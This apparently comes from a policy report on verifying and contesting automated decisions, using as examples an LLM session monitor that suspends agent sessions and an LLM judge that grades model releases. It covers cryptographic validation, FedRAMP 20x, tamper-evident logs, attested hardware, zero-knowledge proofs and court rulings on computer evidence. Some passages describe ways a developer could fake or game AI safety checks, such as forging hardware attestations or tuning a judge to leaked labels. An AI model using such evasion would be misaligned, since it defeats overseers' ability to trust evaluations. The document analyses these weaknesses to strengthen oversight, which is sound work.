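Cryptographic algorithms are exact procedures for jobs such as encrypting a file or signing a message. NIST and its Canadian counterpart have tested products' algorithms since 1995. The tests now use the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP), a set of rules for exchanging messages between a product and a testing server. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* and Fussell's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) describe the steps:

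1. A laboratory tells the server which algorithms the product supports and with what options, such as the message lengths it accepts.
2. The server generates test inputs to match.
3. The product runs the inputs through its algorithms, and the laboratory returns the outputs.
4. The server checks every output. One wrong answer fails the whole set of tests.
5. Once every set has passed, the laboratory requests a validation and identifies the product and the operating environment.
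6. NIST adds the product to a public list.

After a failure, the vendor can correct the product and the laboratory can resubmit the whole set before it expires. Each set counts towards only one validation, so nobody can reuse old questions to certify a new version. The protocol allows someone to inspect the request before step 6, but doesn't require it.

People still do much of the work around the test. Laboratory staff connect the product, declare its capabilities and make sure the outputs come from it. Only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to validations. NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS* explains that they must first complete a full validation on a practice server for each algorithm they want to test, and an administrator reviews the evidence before giving them access. A new laboratory that wants to test only algorithms needs about two to four months for accreditation and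 paperwork, largely because of the on-site audit.

NIST relies on the laboratories because it never receives the product itself. A dishonest laboratory could compute all the answers with someone else's software and submit them under the product's name. The server would not detect this, because the answers would be correct.

An algorithm validation also covers little of the rest of the product, such as how it protects its keys. A separate programme validates the whole cryptographic module, and in recent years this could take up to two years. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, blame the delays on limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. Their draft describes software that lists the evidence a laboratory must supply for a given module and checks its format before NIST's staff see it. NIST is adding these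 tools to the programme in 2026. Celi and colleagues still expect to need a human reviewer to check that a submission makes sense, for instance that nobody has submitted a network switch as a software module.

### Why exact answers matter

The SHA-256 algorithm turns any message into a 256-bit hash, and its published specification determines the correct hash for every message. NIST's server can therefore generate a message, compute its hash and compare that with the product's answer, without asking an expert. A faulty program has practically no chance of producing the right 256 bits by luck. Digital signature algorithms often use random numbers and so have many correct outputs, but the server can verify each one mathematically. NIST can reject a product for a single wrong answer, so it doesn't have to choose an acceptable error rate.

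Even this test covers only the inputs it contains. If a bug affected one message in a million, 1,000 random messages would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, so the server also needs to generate unusual cases on purpose.

No specification determines whether a model's answer about a chemical is dangerous. A server like NIST's could send new answers to the release grader's judge and compare the verdicts with experts' labels, but this would only estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and someone would still have to decide whether those were good enough. Having experts label new answers would also be expensive. If every attempt used 700, the size of the labelled set in the earlier example, a vendor that tried 20 versions would need 14,000. ACVP can show a client the correct answers to the cases it failed, which helps engineers find bugs. If a vendor could see the experts' labels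 for the answers its judge got wrong, it could simply tune the judge to those answers.

Software can check some parts of a release exactly. It can confirm that the judge graded all 10,000 answers, that the program added up the grades correctly, and that the score cleared the threshold that staff set beforehand. A server could reasonably certify that the release followed the company's rule, but not that the model was safe.

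### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, traditionally relied on long documents in which cloud providers described their security controls. Teuscher (2025), a participant in the first pilot of FedRAMP's new approach, argues in *Automating the RMF* that these assessments couldn't keep pace with services that change constantly. The new approach, FedRAMP 20x, dates from March 2025 and uses Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service does.

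FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include keeping tamper-resistant logs and reviewing automatically managed settings for drift. The cloud provider writes software to check whether its service meets an indicator and reports the results in a machine-readable format. For example, a script might list every server each night and flag any that had stopped sending logs to the central store.

During the second pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, which contains rules for that pilot, required providers to check machines at least every seven days, or every three days under a stricter version of the rule. Providers had to check everything else, such as staff procedures, at least every three months. They also had to treat a failure of the checking process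 as a security vulnerability, so a broken script could not count as a passed check.

Independent assessors examined the checks more than the individual results. They had to establish whether the software was effective and whether it covered every part of the service. They could not accept a screenshot as evidence that a setting was correct, because a screenshot shows only one moment. They were forbidden to recommend for or against approval, a decision FedRAMP made itself. Under the current rules, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), each agency still decides for itself whether the risk of using a service is acceptable, and the provider issues a new report every three months.

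FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what would count as a failure and assessors had read the code of the checks. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test, so two services could have passed similar-looking checks after quite different amounts of scrutiny.

The programme was just leaving its pilot stage in late 2026. FedRAMP published final rules for three of its four classes in June, and on 2 November it announced the first full certification in Class C, which roughly matches its old "moderate" level. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that nearly 100 companies had entered the certification pipeline. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* counted seven certifications in Class A, the new entry level, and none in Class B or Class D, the most demanding. According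 to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), FedRAMP has delayed the Class D pilot until January 2027.

These certificates cover a service's security, not the accuracy of its answers. The company with the session monitor could still use the method for the parts of its monitor that software can check. Every day, a script could confirm that the model, prompt and threshold match the monitor's certificate, that every billed session reached the monitor, and that an employee opened each held log in time. The auditor in the earlier example found that the threshold had been wrong for nine days in March, which a daily check would have revealed within a day.

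### What to record about each result

Such checks need a record of every result, including the sessions that the monitor left alone. For one suspended session, the record could look like this:

| Field | Example | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hash of the log exactly as the monitor received it | Whether a log that the company produces is the one the monitor read |
| Model and prompt | Provider, dated model version and hash of the prompt | Whether the certified version was running |
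| Settings | Temperature, context length, numerical precision, provider's safeguards off | Whether a repeat run uses the same conditions |
| Raw score | 91 | How close the decision was |
| Threshold | 90 | Whether the monitor applied the certified rule |
| Time | 14:03:25 UTC on 6 May | Which weekly checks cover the decision |
| Action | Session suspended and notice sent | Whether the software did what the score required |
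| Signature | Code made with the monitoring service's private key | Whether anyone has changed the record |

The company should record the model version that the provider reports with each response, because its own settings show only which version it requested. It should also keep the raw score rather than rely on rerunning the monitor, since the provider may withdraw the old model and a repeat run can give a slightly different score.

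The release grader needs one such record for every answer and another for the final score. It also needs a record of every attempt, including the failed ones.

### Signatures and append-only logs

To make a digital signature, the monitoring service combines the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed this exact record. If someone changes the score from 89 to 91 afterwards, the signature no longer matches. But the company could still sign a false score, or throw away an embarrassing record and sign a new one.

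An append-only log makes the replacement detectable. Software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing or deleting any record changes the root. If the company sends the root to an outsider every hour, any later change to the records it covers will produce a root that doesn't match the outsider's copy. Web browsers rely on similar public logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

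If the log holds about a million records, a customer needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to verify that it contains the record of their suspension, without seeing anyone else's. Someone outside the company must also keep a copy of the root hash, because a company with the only copy could change records and rebuild the whole log undetected.

The log can't reveal an event the company never entered. A signed receipt for each suspension would let the customer show that the log lacks a record it should contain. Nobody receives a receipt for a session that bypassed the monitor, so auditors still need an independent list of sessions, such as the billing records.

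### Secure hardware

Signatures and logs do not show that the certified model produced the score, and hosted models sometimes differ from the published versions. Secure hardware can provide evidence that it did. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory. The processor hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that depends on a secret in the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation, a narrower use of the term than in conformity assessment. A customer or auditor can compare the hash with that of the approved version.

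*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety benchmarks. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into the protected environment. The hardware runs the benchmark and signs the results for a public registry, and users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. This could let an auditor test a secret model on secret questions without either side giving its material to the other. A prototype with Llama 3.1 shows that the method is feasible, but not that it would work for a leading developer's whole release process.

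In tests by Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 processors slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Some of the researchers worked for Phala Network, which sells protected computing services, and the figure leaves out the work of reviewing the software and managing keys.

The greater weakness is that the buyer has to trust the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server. A stranger would struggle to get this access, but a developer with an incentive to fake its own release test may house the server itself. Auditors should therefore prefer to run such tests on hardware that the developer doesn't control.

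### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which, like a hash, binds the developer to those weights without revealing them. The developer then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave certain outputs for certain inputs. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights.

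In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) packaged such proofs into statements that a private model had reached a given accuracy or fairness score on public data. They demonstrated the method on several kinds of model, and the computing required varied among them. Using public data is a problem for the release grader, though, because publishing its requests would give people a tested list of ways to ask for dangerous help.

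A more general obstacle is the time needed to compute proofs. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one pass of an input through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. This was a large advance, but at 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 of the judge's verdicts would take a single processor about 104 days, even if every verdict needed only one pass. Proving how the candidate model wrote its answers would take further computation.

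An auditor could reduce the proving time by asking for proofs for only a random sample of verdicts. The developer would first commit to all 10,000 verdicts, so that it couldn't change any after learning which the auditor had picked. Proofs for 300 verdicts would take about three days. If all were valid, the auditor could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 verdicts came from some other computation.

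Neither attestations nor proofs show that a verdict was right. The judge in the section on accreditation caught only eight of 20 harmful answers. A developer could produce a valid proof that this judge had marked the other 12 harmless, because that is what the judge computed. The developer could also prove that a model passed a test with very easy questions. In NIST's cryptographic tests, the server can check that the answers are right but not which software produced them. Secure hardware could help close that gap, but somebody still has to check the release grader's judge against experts' labels.

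### Keeping records and deleting content

Measuring errors later requires the original material, which can't be recovered from a hash. If the company deletes a session log and keeps only the hash, it can still confirm that somebody else's copy is genuine. If no copy exists, nobody can find out whether the suspension was justified.

There are good reasons to delete the logs anyway. They contain customers' files, messages and passwords, and the release grader's records contain answers that explain how to do dangerous things. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and often gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. The EU AI Act, however, will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. FedRAMP's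 indicators include both tamper-resistant logs and the prompt removal of unwanted federal data when an agency asks for it, even from backups where appropriate, though removal is optional in some cases.

The company can avoid part of the conflict by putting only the short record in the append-only log and storing the content elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each session. Destroying a session's key makes every copy of that session unreadable, including backups, and leaves the log intact. The hash should include a secret random number. Without it, someone could guess a short or predictable input and check the guess against the hash, even after the company had deleted the original.

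The company can also hash each part of a session separately, so that if it later removes a password, an auditor can still verify the rest. A single hash of the whole session would not match after any deletion.

How long to keep the content depends on which checks need it. For the session monitor, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Material | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All session logs | 90 days | Finding missed violations after a sign of drift |
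| Logs of suspended sessions | 18 months | Complaints and the annual audit |
| A random 10,000 sessions from each month | 18 months | Checking which version was running |
| Short records without content | Ten years | Tracing old decisions to a version and a calibration |

Under this schedule, each month's 10,000 random sessions would include only about one missed violation, so if the company discovered after a year that its monitor had been overlooking a certain kind of theft, it could no longer find most of the cases. Keeping every log for longer would solve this, but would expose far more customers if someone stole the archive.

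Deletion requests can also distort the evidence. Customers who misuse agents have a stronger reason than others to ask for their logs to be deleted, so the remaining sample may make the monitor look better than it is. The company should record the date and reason for each deletion, and auditors should report how much of their sample was missing.

In the earlier release grader example, only about 230 of the 10,000 answers were harmful. The developer could encrypt these and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could read them alone. If the model later caused harm, experts could still re-examine the judge's verdicts.

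## Challenging an individual result

Even when a record shows which log the session monitor read and what score it gave, a customer who thinks the suspension was wrong still has to persuade someone to overturn it. How hard that is depends on who has to prove what. Courts have faced this question in cases about speed cameras, accounting software, breath tests and DNA programs. They usually assume at first that an established machine worked, but they differ over what a person may see before having to give a reason for doubt.

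### Speed cameras in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out the basic rule in the 1990s. It defined a "standardised measurement procedure" as one whose conditions and steps are fixed so that the same circumstances should produce the same result. If the police use an approved and verified camera according to its instructions, a court does not have to examine how the camera works. Its judgment normally needs to state only the method and the tolerance deducted. The court investigates further only if it has a concrete reason to suspect an error, such as a second car in the measuring area or a broken verification seal, and a general complaint that software can fail is not enough.

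For years this kept many drivers from getting the evidence they needed to challenge a measurement. A court would examine the measurement only if they gave a concrete reason to doubt it, but the authority held the data that might supply one and often refused to release it.

The Federal Constitutional Court addressed this problem in November 2020, in the case of a driver who had asked for the camera's maintenance history, its verification certificate and the raw measurement data (the signals from which a camera calculates speed). None of this was in his case file, and the lower courts convicted him without giving him access. The Constitutional Court accepted the standardised procedure but ruled that the refusal had violated his right to a fair trial. Drivers may search for errors themselves, even when the authority and the trial court see no need. They must request specific information in good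 time, and it must be connected to the charge and relevant to the defence. If their expert then finds a concrete fault, the trial court must address it.

That right is of little use if the data no longer exist. In July 2019, the constitutional court of the state of Saarland considered a laser camera that calculated a driver's speed without storing the raw data. The court overturned the driver's conviction because he had no way to check the result, and held that a fair trial includes the chance to test the factual basis of a conviction. It did not find that the camera was inaccurate.

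Most other German courts rejected this reasoning, arguing that type approval and regular verification already make the reading reliable, and that a right to see existing data does not oblige the state to create more. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint about unstored data as inadmissible because the driver had not adequately shown that the constitution requires storage. The Saarland ruling therefore remains a minority view, but it is the better model for the session monitor, because storing the log of a suspended session costs little and an expert can learn much more from it than from a camera's signals.

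A session monitor would also fit the German definition badly, because a language model may give different verdicts on the same log. Even perfectly repeatable verdicts could be wrong. For example, a monitor might mistake a certain backup job for theft every night, producing the same wrong result under the same conditions.

### Computer evidence in England and Wales

In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a statement from a computer inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, wanted the rule changed. According to Law Gazette, the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, amid concern that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

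Courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. In theory, the defence needs only some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that the computer worked, but producing that evidence can be impossible for someone who has never seen the system's error reports.

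The Post Office's Horizon system shows how hard it can be to challenge an individual result. Horizon kept the accounts of post office branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing money and often prosecuted. Computer Weekly reports the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls.

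In December 2019, after a long civil case, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew, and that a fair trial had not been possible in cases that depended on Horizon's data.

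The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, an increase from about 8 a year to more than 50. This sixfold rise should have made prosecutors ask whether the cause was the new accounting system or a change in subpostmasters' behaviour, although a new system might also expose real thefts that the old one missed. In May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed convictions in bulk, without requiring each person to appeal.

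In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption would not prevent such failures. This is partly right, since a dishonest prosecutor could also have lied about Horizon under section 69. But someone at the Post Office would then have had to claim in each case that the system was working, and the defendant could have questioned that person. Under the presumption, the Post Office could gain from not looking for faults.

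### The state of reform

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. One response, from the research project Probable Futures, proposed shifting the burden to the prosecution and dividing technology into three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Courts would examine the first tier most closely. A language-model monitor would belong in that tier, while a speed camera would be a regulated device.

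In March 2026, a cross-party group in the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption. The text, in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This meets the main objection to section 69, because prosecutors would have had to prove that a till or telephone exchange worked only if someone had a reasonable basis to dispute it.

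The group withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, Baroness Levitt. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He observed that this would leave the presumption in place. Hansard records that Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A new disclosure rule could address her concern if it applied before the defendant had identified a fault.

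Little progress has been visible since then. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for its June meeting contain no item on computer evidence. The committee agreed at that meeting that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The same limit might apply to computer evidence, in which case the rules could improve notice and disclosure but not remove the presumption. The government does not appear to have published a response to its call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, and the presumption was apparently still in force in late 2026.

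### Source code in New Jersey

Some American defendants have obtained access to the program itself. In *State v. Chun*, the 2008 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted the Alcotest 7110, defendants wanted experts to examine the device's source code. The manufacturer, Dräger, resisted at first but later agreed to an independent review. The reviewers found a programming error that could produce a wrong result in some tests with a third breath sample, and the court ordered the state to have it corrected. Other criticisms, such as the programmers' failure to follow industry standards, did not persuade the court that the readings were generally unreliable.

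After *Chun*, defendants could no longer expect to reargue the device's general reliability in every case. But the prosecution still had to show that the particular device was in working order and that a qualified operator had carried out the test properly. It also had to hand over certain calibration documents. This division later mattered in the case of the missing thermometer check.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a program for interpreting mixed DNA. The program had linked Corey Pickett, a murder defendant, to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers wanted to examine the source code before a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. The developer, Cybergenetics, called the code a trade secret. It offered to let an expert read about 170,000 lines of it, provided the expert took only handwritten notes and accepted $1 million of liability if the code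 leaked.

The appeals court ordered the state to provide the code and related documents under a protective order, which restricts who may see material and what they may do with it. Pickett had to show a rational basis for the request, supported by experts, and say specifically what he needed, but he did not have to identify a bug first. The court also considered how to protect the company's property. It noted that reviewers had found faults in other DNA programs and was not satisfied with validation studies alone when the defence had no independent way to test them.

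Source code would be less useful to someone challenging a language model. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and an expert cannot find the cause of a wrong suspension by reading them. The equivalent of *Pickett* would be permission to run the certified monitor on logs of the challenger's choice, with access to the prompt, the threshold and earlier test results. An expert could then remove commands from the customer's log one at a time and see which removal changes the verdict.

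### A match that nobody had looked at

*United States v. Wilson* (2021) is about what the police may do with an unreviewed result. Google's software found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails had the same hashes as files that Google employees had classified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported the match automatically, without any employee opening Wilson's files. A police officer received the report, looked at the images without a warrant, and used what he saw to obtain warrants for further searches.

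American police may generally repeat, without a warrant, a search that a private company has already made. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that this rule did not cover the officer's search, because nobody at Google had viewed Wilson's files and the officer learned more by opening them than he had from Google's report. The court overturned Wilson's conviction without finding that the match was wrong. Police in the same position can use such a report to apply for a warrant.

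Other courts are divided. The Sixth Circuit decided in 2020 that hash matching is so reliable that opening a matched file reveals nothing significant. In 2024 the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth about the search, but let the prosecution use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would hardly apply to the session monitor, whose verdict is a judgement about a log that nobody has seen before. If the company reports a suspended customer to the police, it should state whether an employee has read the log.

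### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts admit an expert's opinion under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. A party might avoid this test by presenting an AI system's output through a witness who only ran the system, instead of an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to prevent this.

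The first draft applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. Of the 59 public comments, three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted revisions, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert, which was the opposite of its purpose.

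The committee's redraft of May 2026 covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines broadly enough to include an LLM judge or monitor. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court can rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The other side must get reasonable notice.

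According to a draft note, judges would usually consider whether someone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its records allow anyone to reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been proved, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and showing from validation studies that it makes few errors. Because judges would look for validation in similar circumstances, a test of the session monitor on English sessions would carry little weight in a dispute about a Spanish one.

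The Department of Justice opposes the rule and considers the problem hypothetical, but a federal public defender told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She accepted that software that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but thought an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents should face Rule 702's test. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the rule redundant. That objection is unconvincing because Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, which is why the committee drafted the rule.

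The committee held the redraft back to discuss it first with technical experts and lawyers at a small conference in autumn 2026. It agreed that the text had changed enough to need a new round of public comment. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee took no action in June. No later decision appears to have been published. The committee's chair said that a companion rule on deepfakes could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if published in summer 2026, so Rule 707 is unlikely to apply before late 2029.

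### Why reversal rates misstate error rates

Companies often publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this can be much higher than the system's error rate if customers are more likely to appeal wrong decisions than correct ones. Suppose the session monitor makes 900 correct suspensions and 47 wrong ones in a month, an error rate of about 5%. If 60% of the wrongly suspended customers appeal and 5% of the others do, the company receives 28 valid appeals and 45 invalid ones. Reviewers who decide every case correctly will reverse 38% of the appealed suspensions.

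If misusers then learn that complaining is free and half of them complain, the company will receive 450 invalid complaints and the same 28 valid ones. The reversal rate will fall to 6%, although the monitor has not changed. The rate also depends on the reviewers. If they defer to the monitor and accept only half of the valid complaints, the reversal rate falls from the original 38% to 19%, and the monitor looks better because the reviewers rejected valid complaints.

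Outsiders can conclude little about how many bans were wrong from Anthropic's figures for January to June 2026. If all 42,000 reversals were right and concerned bans from that period, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans (0.37%) were wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that people did appeal, about 1.2 million were wrong. The true number could be between these or outside them. People who don't appeal have not necessarily accepted the result. Michigan's fraud review found an 85% reversal rate for computer-resolved cases, all involving people who had not appealed.

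The company will learn even less about misses from appeals. A customer whose agent steals passwords will not complain that the monitor let it continue. The owner of the passwords has a reason to complain but may not know about the theft, or that a monitor should have stopped it. Nobody will appeal a mistaken pass by the release grader either. The company should give outsiders a way to report suspected misuse, but such reports can't replace its weekly re-checks and inserted violations. Complaints are more useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody thought to test for.

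### A presumption or proof each time

A presumption of correctness saves courts from hearing the same technical argument repeatedly. It makes sense for speed cameras, which produce huge numbers of readings that people rarely have reason to doubt. Requiring proof in every case can also become a formality, in which an employee who knows little about a system signs a statement that it works.

The case for requiring proof that a machine worked correctly is strongest when its owner holds all the evidence, as in Horizon. A rule that the challenger must show a fault is fair only if the challenger can look for one. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that France, Germany and India are more restrictive about computer evidence and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt. He was relying on a short summary from the minister, and the German rule for speed cameras is more lenient than that summary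 implies, but his point that courts can cope with stricter rules is reasonable.

New Jersey's division of the question would suit the session monitor. The certificate could settle the monitor's general error rates, but in each challenged case the company would have to show that the certified version was running, that the monitor received the complete log, and that the session was of a permitted kind. If the company couldn't show all three, it couldn't rely on the certificate.

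Even with that proof, presuming that the monitor worked is different from presuming that the customer misused an agent. A German speed camera that works correctly rarely flags a driver who obeyed the limit, because the authorities subtract a tolerance from the measured speed. But a session monitor can work exactly as certified and still suspend 47 harmless sessions a month.

The company also cannot presume that a complaint is wrong just because 95% of its suspensions are right. In the first example, only 62% of the 73 customers who complain were correctly suspended, because customers who were wrongly suspended are more likely to complain.

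The number of cases also matters. A court system with huge numbers of speeding cases needs a shortcut, but the company receives only 73 complaints a month, fewer than three a day, so someone can read each log and decide afresh whether misuse occurred. The monitor's verdict should be enough to justify a short suspension, but it should not count as evidence once the customer has challenged it.

### A challenge procedure for the session monitor

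| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the customer immediately that software suspended the session, and how to challenge it |
| Reasons | Names the suspected kind of misuse and the action that led to the suspension |
| Record | Gives the customer the session log, and stops any scheduled deletion of it |
| Independent re-test | Has two reviewers read the log without seeing the monitor's score or each other's opinion |
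| Deadline | Decides within four hours, or lets the session continue with risky actions on hold |
| Correction | Restores the session, corrects the customer's record and looks for similar cases |

The customer should be able to start a review by identifying the session, without having to prove anything. A short explanation may help, for example that the unfamiliar server belongs to the customer's backup provider. The reviewers should check such claims, since a thief can also write a plausible explanation.

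Giving reasons helps honest customers but can also show misusers what to avoid, so the notice can leave out the score, the threshold and the list of malicious servers. The reviewers need to see all the evidence on whether misuse occurred, except the score. If the company wants to close an account or accuse someone of a crime, the customer's expert should also be able to test the monitor under a confidentiality agreement, much as the court ordered in *Pickett*.

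Running the monitor again is a useful check on the record, but it is not an independent re-test, because a monitor that misclassified a backup as theft the first time will probably do so again. The reviewers should be people who did not set the monitor's rules and who have the authority to overrule it. The company can hide the monitor's verdict from them as the auditor did, by mixing in logs from cases that did not lead to a suspension.

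The company's deadline has to be short because an agent that stops for a week may be useless to its owner. If reviewers miss the deadline, the session should continue with risky actions on hold. Letting the session continue gives the company a reason to employ enough reviewers, and holding risky actions prevents a thief from getting them through by complaining on a Sunday night and waiting for the deadline to pass. The same arrangement works when the two reviewers disagree, until a third has read the log.

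Customers need longer to challenge a result. The period should begin when the customer receives the notice, to avoid the problem with Michigan's 30-day limit. If the company keeps the logs of suspended sessions for 18 months, it could accept challenges for a year and still have time to investigate.

A successful challenge may reveal a mistake that affected other people. Suppose reviewers discover that the monitor flags nightly copies to one backup provider as theft. The company should search its saved logs of suspended sessions, about 17,000 over 18 months, for the same pattern. Reviewers can then read the matching logs, and the company can notify customers whose sessions were wrongly suspended and correct their records without waiting for them to complain. It should also add a backup of this kind to the harmless sessions it inserts each week.

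The Post Office cases show what happens when nobody takes responsibility for this step. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the Lords that it was also faulty. Parliament's Act did not clear the people convicted on Capture's figures, so they had to challenge their convictions individually. In March 2026 the first case, that of a woman who had already died, was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.
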